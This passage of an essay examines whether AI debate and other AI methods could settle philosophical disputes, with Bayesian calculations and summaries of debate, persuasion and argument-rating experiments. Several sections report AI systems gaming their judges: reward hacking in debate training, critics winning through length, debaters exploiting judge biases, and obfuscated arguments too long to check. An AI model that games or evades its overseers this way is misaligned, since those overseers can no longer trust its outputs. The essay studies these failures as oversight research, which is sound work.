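| Human arguers could settle them with more time | 25% | 0.30 | 10% |

Because the hypotheses start out equally likely, each one's final probability is its entry in the third column divided by the column's sum, 3.15. This gives 0.95/3.15, or 30.2%, for each of the first three hypotheses and 0.30/3.15, or 9.5%, for the last.

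The record is evidence against the hypothesis that human arguers only need more time, since they would probably have settled more by now if it were true. Chalmers's working assumption that people can eventually answer the big questions fits this hypothesis, though he thinks they may also need new methods. Someone who shares his optimism might think the record is fairly likely under the hypothesis, and give it a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The hypothesis would then end at 17%.

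The record of disagreement doesn't change the relative odds of the other three hypotheses. Under each of them, we would expect human philosophers arguing before human audiences to fail to agree, and for most of history nobody has tried anything else. The record is therefore not enough to conclude either that AI debate must fail on philosophy or that the human arguers were the problem.

If greater ability helped, we might expect the most able philosophers to agree more than the rest. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* says that they disagree with each other about as often as philosophers in general do. This is some evidence against both hypotheses on which greater ability would settle the questions, but it is weak, because the gap between a good philosopher and a great one may be tiny compared with the gap between either and a future AI system.

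Debates between much stronger AI systems would be more informative. Suppose human judges watched many of them and stayed as divided as before. If this result had probability 0.95 under the first and third hypotheses and 0.3 under the second and fourth, the probabilities of the four hypotheses would become about 41%, 13%, 41% and 4%. We would have good reason to doubt that stronger arguers are enough, but we still couldn't tell whether stronger judges would help. To find out, people would have to let AI systems judge the arguments, then decide whether to trust verdicts they could not reach themselves.

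### Reasons to expect better

Chalmers briefly suggests that if the big questions are too hard for humans, people might build artificial beings more intelligent than themselves, who could build still more intelligent ones. This might eventually produce creatures able to answer the questions, though he does not predict that it will. It would also go beyond AI debate, since these creatures might know the answers without being able to convince a human judge.

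Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a fuller case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. He gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he thinks AI systems would probably get closer to the right answers than humans do.

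One of his reasons is speed. Once AI systems can do a vast amount of thinking, slow physical experiments may hold up the sciences, but they would hold up philosophy much less, because problems like Newcomb's don't require a laboratory. He accepts that this only shows philosophical progress could be fast if the systems can make any.

A reader commenting on Forethought's website objects that philosophers rely on evidence more than this suggests. We believe that stars still exist after they pass beyond the observable universe, although nobody can check, because well-tested physics gives us no reason to think they vanish. The objection matters for questions about time or the mind, where new physics or neuroscience might change how likely each view is to be true. It seems less relevant to Newcomb's problem, which stipulates all the facts.

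Bentham's Bulldog also argues by analogy with human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, yet the general intelligence that resulted allowed people to learn some philosophy. Developers could aim at philosophical ability directly, so they should be able to do better than evolution did. But several of his examples of what philosophers have learned are negative, such as that average utilitarianism is false, so the analogy gives less support to the hope that AI systems will find positive answers.

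Bentham's Bulldog proposes to produce better AI philosophers through repeated grading. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers would modify the systems to earn better grades. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it. The plan works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to write like him. In a podcast discussion with him for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

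Even a working ladder might not lead to agreement. Kantians can already recognise an excellent utilitarian paper, and they remain Kantians. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. He replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and that some level of competence in philosophy presumably lets them see which moral theory is true. But biologists also had fossils and the distribution of species, which evolution explained much better than its rivals. The comparison holds only if the arguments in ethics favour one theory as clearly as that evidence favoured evolution.

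The essay's other main plan comes from Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI. It avoids asking anyone to grade philosophy:

1. Developers train several highly capable AI systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for instance, and another to simple theories.
2. They test the systems on questions with answers that people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
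3. They ask the most successful systems the questions that nobody can check.

Judging approaches by how well they do on checkable questions seems the most promising of the proposals, because success doesn't depend on anyone's philosophical opinions. It could expose general faults such as overconfidence or motivated reasoning, but it gives us no way to choose between approaches that do equally well. Suppose two systems differ only in how they treat the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. One relies on the intuition that the killing is wrong, and the other on the principle that more well-being is better. Both could still forecast elections and prove theorems equally well.

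Even where approaches perform differently, the plan depends on another premise that can be denied, that what works on checkable questions also works on the others. Suppose systems with a strong preference for simple theories made the best forecasts. A physicalist might take this as support, since physicalism is arguably simpler than dualism. A dualist could reply that simplicity is a good guide to physics but a poor one to consciousness. Another reader of the Forethought essay suggested also asking whether a system's reasoning norms are plausible in themselves. This is sensible, but it leaves part of the decision to humans, who disagree about such norms.

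### AI as a tool for philosophers

AI systems could help philosophers without settling any questions themselves. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros compare the possible effect to that of writing, which freed philosophers from relying on memory and conversation. They describe six kinds of tool, which would recommend relevant work, summarise a literature, relate positions to one another, simulate a philosopher or the defender of a view, translate arguments into formal logic, and work out what follows from a set of claims.

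Some of these tools are relevant to the causes of disagreement. A reasoning tool could show that two premises of an argument use the same word in different senses, which would help with verbal disputes. It could also check which combinations of thousands of claims about the mind are consistent. But several incompatible combinations would probably each be internally consistent, and the tool would not show which is true.

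Clay and Ontiveros conclude that AI tools would probably speed up progress a good deal. They count progress as an increase in philosophers' true beliefs and knowledge, or in the steps that lead to them, such as finding errors and asking better questions. Their conclusion is plausible on this definition, which doesn't require agreement on the big questions. Their comparison with writing also suggests that progress need not bring agreement. Writing helped philosophers enormously, but they used it to develop more sophisticated versions of positions that they still dispute.

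Noichl's *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* presents a small example of a tool for mapping positions. He collected 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and used language models available in 2024 to identify 6,059 positions discussed in them and score each paper's attitude to a position from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). He then arranged the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, with groups on opposite sides slightly apart. The map separated defenders and critics of some well-known arguments. Noichl presents this kind of work as a lower bound on what AI can do for philosophy, and at the time he doubted that such models would soon produce interesting philosophy of their own.

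Language models might also learn the moves philosophers use repeatedly, such as adopting a pluralist position in one field after seeing it in another. A speaker at the AAP Conference, a meeting of Australasian philosophers in July 2026, gave this example and argued that models good at recognising patterns may be able to contribute to progress in this way.

Proofs may suit AI systems especially well. A system could search thousands of combinations of plausible principles for conflicts like the one in the population theorem, and a program could check each formal proof. Finding a result that teaches philosophers something would be harder.

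Even an important proof can leave a dispute open. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Many utilitarians welcomed the result. Peter Diamond objected that when two people need something equally, tossing a coin for it can be better than giving it to one of them, although a sum that weights them equally ranks the two options as equally good. He therefore rejected one of the axioms as a requirement on society. AI systems could produce many more such theorems, but philosophers would still have to choose which axioms to keep.

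### Where a philosophical debate would end

A weak judge can settle the prime-counting debate because every false total depends on a smaller false claim, so the dispute can be narrowed to a single number. The debate about the photograph can likewise be narrowed to a single pixel. Debates about big questions usually can't be narrowed to something so easy to check.

Suppose two AI systems debate the zombie argument, and the one defending physicalism denies that being able to conceive of zombies shows they are possible. Strong debaters would pursue each reply much further than philosophers have. But eventually the judge has to decide whether a premise is true, with only their own sense of its plausibility to go on.

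The verdict could then depend heavily on who is judging. Of the philosophers in the 2009 survey who found zombies conceivable, 61% thought them impossible and 39% thought them possible. If a debate changed none of their minds, two judges picked at random from this group would disagree 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

Making the debaters stronger doesn't obviously help, because a better proponent finds new support for the premise while an equally good opponent finds new ways to reject it. Irving and colleagues say that a debate isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's opinion at the end. They suggest asking for the judge's view at several points to see whether it settles. On a big question, two very strong debaters might keep changing the judge's opinion for as long as the debate lasted.

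The best reply for AI debate is that many premises may be easy to deny only because nobody has worked out what denying them involves. A strong debater might show that anyone who rejects a claim about possibility must also give up something nearly everyone believes. Special relativity raised a similar problem for presentism. If AI systems could do the same for many positions, agreement might grow a good deal even if no single argument were decisive.

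A further difficulty, which Irving and colleagues note, is that a debate follows one line of argument and narrows to a single point, whereas many judgements combine different kinds of evidence. They suggest that a debater summarise the overall case and let the opponent challenge any part of it. This works perfectly when the overall case is just the sum of its parts. But some philosophers agree about a theory's drawbacks and differ only over whether to accept it, and focusing on one part of the case would miss that disagreement.

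### Training without correct answers

Questions like these are conceptual, meaning that they have no accessible correct answer to check against and no agreed method, though people can still weigh the arguments. Developers can improve a model's mathematics by rewarding proofs that a program verifies, and its programming by running the code. For a conceptual question, they can only base the reward on someone's opinion of the answer. If the judges all tend to miss the same kind of flaw, training will favour arguments that have it. An opponent can point out the flaw, but that helps only if the judges can recognise it.

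Irving and colleagues expect the best debaters to use strategies that affect the judge's biases. They say this will help if bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise. When answers can be checked, developers could find out which is happening by counting how often the winning debater was right. They cannot do this for conceptual questions, so a model that had learned to argue persuasively for false philosophical views might look the same as one that had learned to argue well for true ones.

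Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, thinks this is a serious danger. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai describes several ways a world with advanced AI could still get philosophy right. In one, people spend thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AI. In another, AI systems obey their users and protect those who care about philosophy until they find the answers. Dai argues that all such outcomes look hard to reach because competition pushes people to act early, coordination is difficult, and human minds have weaknesses.

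Dai has also argued that people understand why science works much better than they understand why philosophy works. If so, methods that make AI systems good at science may not make them good at philosophy. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses the worry that AI systems' philosophical ability will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Philosophy and these other subjects all require intelligence and careful thinking, but Dai says that cryptographers have plenty of both and that most of them are not especially good philosophers. This is only an impression, but the example of human experts gives little reason to expect skill in one subject to bring skill in another automatically.

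Dai also worries about the size of the tree of arguments. If every statement had three serious replies, there would be 59,049 lines of argument ten replies deep. Nobody knows how much of the tree one has to explore to solve a philosophical problem, and philosophers who have read the same part of it often reach different conclusions. AI debate addresses the tree's size by having the judge follow only one path, but it needs debaters who can tell which path matters and a judge who can evaluate the statement at the end of it.

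Dai has suggested that a pause in AI development would give people time to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it finds answers, or on making AI systems better philosophers. With a good theory of how philosophy works, developers would know what to train for. But metaphilosophy is part of philosophy, and philosophers disagree about it too.

### When AI systems agree

When people can't check AI systems' answers against known correct ones, they might look at whether different systems agree. Bentham's Bulldog recommends this. He says that we should expect the systems to converge if they are finding the truth, and that we could trust them on the subjects where they agree. He adds that agreement between systems built by very different methods would be evidence that they were tracking the truth.

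The strength of the evidence depends on how independent the systems are. Models trained in similar ways on much the same human writing may make the same mistakes. The ladder of evaluators could make this problem worse, because each generation would learn from the previous one's grades.

Statisticians can work out how many independent opinions a group of related ones is worth. Suppose that n models each estimate some quantity, that their errors all have variance v, and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

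(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the group is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more models hardly helps, since even a million would count as slightly fewer than two. Reducing the correlation helps much more. If it were 0.1, the same 100 models would count as about nine.

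The same point applies to yes-or-no questions. Suppose each model has a 60% chance of being right, and there is a 50% chance that all the models take their answer from a common source, such as an assumption that runs through their training data. Otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two models is again 0.5. If all 100 give the same answer, they almost certainly took it from the common source, because 100 independent models with this accuracy would practically never be unanimous. Someone who began with no view should therefore be 60% confident in their answer, the same as if she had asked only one of them.

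Shulman's plan would probably lower the correlation, since it deliberately uses systems that reason in different ways. The systems might still share errors that come from human writing, such as a mistaken intuition that nearly everyone has. Nobody can measure that part of the correlation directly on conceptual questions, because that would require knowing when the models are wrong.

Agreement among models would be more impressive if they came to accept a view that most of the philosophy in their training data rejects, and reached it by different arguments, because copying would then be a less likely explanation. If models with nearly the same training instead remained divided about physicalism after long reflection, their differences in background would explain little of the split, and we would have some reason to think that the arguments don't settle the question.

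## What experiments with AI systems show so far

Most experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge is right. They can't measure a judge's accuracy this way on free will or physicalism. The few experiments that involve philosophy mostly measure something else, such as whether AI systems and human experts agree about the quality of an argument.

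### Debates about matters of fact

In some early experiments where debate between AI systems helped judges, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. The debates helped weaker judges, and they helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But a debater with the text can point to the passage that supports its answer, and philosophers have no such text. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran debates in 2024 in which the debaters had no extra information, judges did not consistently do better than when they answered without a debate.

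Another complication is that real judges usually have opinions already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges first said whether they thought a factual claim was true and how confident they were. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy. For comparison, other judges took part in what researchers call consultancy, where they talked to a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

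Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, took a similar approach with 507 human judges. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended rival statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. The table shows how often judges picked the true statement before and after the debate.

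| Judge | Method | Before (%) | After (%) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | No |
| Groups of people, voting by confidence | Debate | 45.8 | 65.3 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4 | 76.6 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

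Debate clearly helped the human judges, but by how much is uncertain. Judges who saw a debate started ten points below those who had a consultant and finished nine points above them, so part of their gain may reflect an unlucky start. Even after the debate, they did only moderately better than a coin toss.

People were more often right when they were confident, though. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of all judgements made after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. If this held for philosophy, people could give more weight to confident verdicts. But Carro and colleagues could find the pattern only because they knew the answers, and philosophers on opposite sides are often equally confident.

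Debate sometimes strengthened the beliefs AI judges already had. Carro and colleagues instructed some Claude Sonnet 4 judges to hold the true general belief about a subject and others to hold the false one. After the debates, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% in the first group and fell from 13% to 8% in the second. This resembles the myside bias that Smith describes in people. Other models did better, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

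Discussion made panels of AI judges more accurate only when the judges were varied. Accuracy in panels of seven different judges rose from 58% to 64% when they discussed the debate, while panels of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate. This fits the earlier point that models with correlated errors add little to one another. In the panels of identical judges, those in the minority gave up their view more often when it was correct than when it was incorrect.

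Judges also responded to features unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. The researchers made one side's case longer, filled it with jargon, added fallacies or changed where information appeared. They did this both for the side that accused the culprit and for the side that accused an innocent suspect, and verdicts moved toward the altered side by 8.6 points on average. The researchers kept only alterations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

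### Letting the debaters change their minds

Debaters who must defend fixed positions have no reason to admit that the other side is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two strong models that disagreed about a difficult exam question looked for the specific premise or step behind their disagreement. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then read the conversation and chose an answer.

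The researchers used 620 questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. On average, the weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after an ordinary debate. Without help, it was right only about 20% of the time. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have given the right answer half the time, so ordinary debate seems to have narrowed the choice to two answers without helping the judge choose between them.

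The collaborative method's better result needs a similar qualification. Always following the stronger model would have given 64.6%, although a judge without the answers would not know which model was stronger. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer, so success depended almost entirely on whether that answer was right. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap."

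If two AI systems used this method to discuss free will and both became compatibilists, their agreement would look the same whether they were right or wrong. The method could still be useful because it asks the models to identify the premise that divides them. But philosophers who disagree about zombies have often done this already and still disagree about the premise.

### Debate as a training method

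The experiments above tested models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate during training. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a copy of the model also criticised the solution and received a reward if the judge rejected it.

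In the ordinary version, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate produced a little under half as much improvement.

This is probably the best evidence so far that debate can improve training. But in early trials the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms, which the judge tended to favour, and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting the length of the criticisms, and they think that without some such restriction a critic would normally learn to exploit the judge.

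The researchers also kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to monitor it. Developers who trained a model on philosophy would have no such answers to check against, so they could not tell from rising rewards whether the model was reasoning better or exploiting the judge. A limit on length removes one known fault, but developers would have to find any others by reading the arguments, and those faults might mislead them as well as the judge.

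### Arguments too long to check

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither the opposing debater nor the judge can locate. Beth Barnes wrote about this problem for AI debate in 2020. Suppose one step in a debater's 1,000-step argument is false, and the judge has time to check 20 steps chosen at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the error. The opponent can say that there must be a mistake, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

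The debate about the number of primes avoids this problem because a perfect opponent knows which half of the range contains the error. A real AI system might have good reason to think the total is wrong but not know which half is miscounted. The judge also cannot rely on each step looking plausible, because small chances of error add up over 1,000 steps.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way to keep an honest debater from losing just because the other side has produced an argument too complicated to untangle. One debater acts as a prover and the other as an estimator, and they repeat the same procedure on parts of the problem. The case for this method is mainly theoretical so far.

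Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, think that obfuscated arguments are at least as serious a problem in philosophy as elsewhere. They could well be right about future AI systems, which might defend a view with hundreds of pages of connected reasoning. But many disputes persist without any obfuscation. The zombie argument, for example, can be stated in five lines, and its contested steps are well known.

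### Why known answers are not enough

All the accuracy figures so far come from comparing verdicts with answers the researchers already had. They show that debate can help people correct mistakes about aircraft or exam questions under some conditions, but they do not measure how well debate works on questions for which nobody has a correct answer.

Methods that work on questions with known answers may not work on philosophical ones, although someone could argue, as in Shulman's plan, that they probably do. Someone who denies that supersonic airliners existed has to explain away photographs, tickets and passengers' memories, and an opponent can keep producing such evidence until the denial becomes absurd. Physicalists and dualists don't have to explain away brain scans in the same way.

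The failures are easier to apply to philosophy than the successes. If length and jargon influence judges of arguments about a detective story with a definite solution, they could also influence judges of an argument about consciousness. Nobody could show those judges afterwards that they had picked the wrong side.

### Rating philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of missing answers by rating arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether an objection to it is relevant or misses the point. The researchers therefore collected critiques of short texts that defend a position, and asked how good each critique was. The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, in subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. AI models wrote about half of the critiques.

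Six people gave 1,458 ratings between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored each critique on seven points:

- Centrality: how much the position depends on the claims that the critique attacks.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what it says is true.
- Clarity: how well a careful reader can tell what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
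- Single issue: whether it concentrates on one objection.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

One of the positions is a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought." This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique identifies the second premise as the moral one, since it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

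To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues calculate a loss, which is 0 when the ratings are identical. For a reasonably clear critique, the formula is

loss = 0.5 × O + 0.2 × SC + 0.1 × R + 0.1 × C + 0.05 × D + 0.05 × I

Each letter stands for the size of the difference between two raters' scores: O for overall, R for correctness, C for clarity, D for dead weight and I for single issue. SC is the size of the difference in the product of their strength and centrality scores. The researchers combine these two scores because raters often agreed about how much damage a critique did but split it differently between strength and centrality.

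Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, so her ratings serve as the standard. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his average loss against her original ratings was 0.139. The best model tested, GPT-5, had a loss of 0.208, about 50% higher. Two other raters, who covered fewer critiques, had losses of 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 respectively for GPT-5 on the same critiques. On a separate task, judging which critique of a position was better, GPT-5's weighted error was 0.080, less than half the 0.173 for random guessing.

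Models that did better on other tasks generally did better on this one too, which is some reason to hope that philosophical judgement improves with general ability. But giving a model extra time to "think" before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training does not carry over. If so, it would support Dai's worry that AI systems' philosophical ability will fall behind their technical ability.

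These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what newer ones can do. The figures may also overstate how well the models understood the arguments. The researchers' long critiques were almost always strong and the models' critiques were often weak, so a model could score fairly well by recognising whether a researcher or a model had written each one.

### How far the raters agreed

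The researchers also tested whether people could reach agreement about arguments by discussing them. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences in writing and in two meetings totaling seven or eight hours. They were to change a rating only for reasons about the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

Each rater's average loss against the group's eventual average fell from between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion to between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. Most of the large disagreements had come from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and only three remained. The raters had opposite opinions about whether one critique's conclusion was true but largely agreed about how strong the critique was.

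Of the three disagreements that remained, one was about how to interpret a text, and another was about whether a position had already taken an objection into account. The third concerned a thought experiment about freedom, in which one person is born without legs and another loses both legs at birth on a government's orders. The critique is that it is counterintuitive to call only the second person unfree to walk, since neither can walk. Cooper and three others could all follow this argument, but before the discussion Cooper rated its strength at 0.30 and the others rated it between 0.70 and 0.83.

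Disagreements like the third one matter most for the big questions. The zombie argument and the case of the surgeon also depend on how people react to an imagined situation. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in such reactions caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation. That may be because most of their critiques did not rest on a single contested intuition.

The agreement may also be due to who the raters were. Four of the six wrote the paper, and they probably have similar ideas about what makes an argument good. A group that included Thomists, Kantians and physicalists might have kept many more of its disagreements. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have got different results. Each rater was also compared with an average that included their own scores, which makes the final agreement look a little closer than it was.

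The test still gives some support to the plan, described earlier, to have philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning whatever their conclusions, because at least some people can apply such a standard to views they reject. It is less clear what the grades would achieve, since philosophers who agree that an objection is good often use it to improve opposing theories. A model trained on the grades might help them do this faster.

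Other experiments with philosophical material have different aims. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a language model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers who had taken a survey about scientific realism. On average, the imitations' answers were similar to those of the real people, though slightly less inclined toward realism and more consistent. The experiment tested how well a model reproduces opinions, not whether it can tell which are right. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows users the assumptions behind different answers to an open-ended question. The 15 people who tried it, some of them on philosophical essays, said it helped them see those assumptions and explore the alternatives.

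### Persuasion and truth

AI systems can already change people's minds more effectively than expert humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of conversations unrelated to politics.

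The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could earn bonuses for doing well. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they still did worse than the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

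Speed and volume seem to explain most of the advantage. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell when they were hearing more of them.

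This is why winning over an audience is poor evidence of being right. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system. Suppose such a system would convert 48% of its opponents to a true claim and also 48% to a false one. Then learning that it had converted someone should not affect our view of the claim at all. If it would convert 48% to a true claim and 40% to a false one, a person who started out undecided should become only about 55% confident:

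0.48 / (0.48 + 0.40) ≈ 0.55

These rates for true and false claims are invented, since the experiments did not measure them and many of the policy questions have no agreed answer. Participants in the study also heard only one side. AI debate adds an opponent who can challenge false claims, and Carro and colleagues' results suggest this helps. But the opponent may not have time to answer every claim, and the judge still has to recognise which answers are good.

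When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Judges may therefore not keep the opinions they give right after a debate. For philosophy, asking them again after a year, when they had forgotten the speeches and read some replies, would be more informative. Lasting agreement would still not show that the judges had been right, but it would be harder to attribute to the pressure of a fast conversation.

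### What the contrast with mathematics shows

Mathematicians have a better defence against persuasive errors than philosophers do. A proof with a false step fails at that step when a person or a program checks it, however many people it has convinced. Cooper and colleagues note that reasoning models have progressed rapidly on tasks with verifiable feedback, including mathematics and programming.

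The checks also matter after training. Until someone works through an AI system's purported proof of a new theorem, or a program checks a formal version of it, readers have much the same evidence for it as for a philosophical essay, which is that the argument looks good to them. An AI system could write hundreds of such proofs quickly, but they would add to mathematical knowledge only as fast as people or programs could check them.

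In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, all of the training methods started with the same model and the same problems, and the one with access to the correct answers did best. AI systems may therefore have made more progress in mathematics than in philosophy partly because they get better feedback in mathematics, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that they are incapable of philosophy. Better ways of evaluating philosophical arguments, perhaps including ratings like those of Cooper and colleagues, might reduce the difference.

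Success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI systems will settle philosophical questions. A system can become very good at finding proofs from accepted axioms without becoming any better at deciding whether to accept a disputed premise. Mathematicians can also face such decisions. The standard axioms leave Hilbert's first problem open, and no program can determine whether mathematicians should adopt a new axiom that would answer it.

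Progress is much easier to see where there is a way to check it, so the contrast does not show that philosophical questions have no answers either. If an AI system wrote a sound argument tomorrow that settled whether people have free will, no program could confirm that its premises were true.
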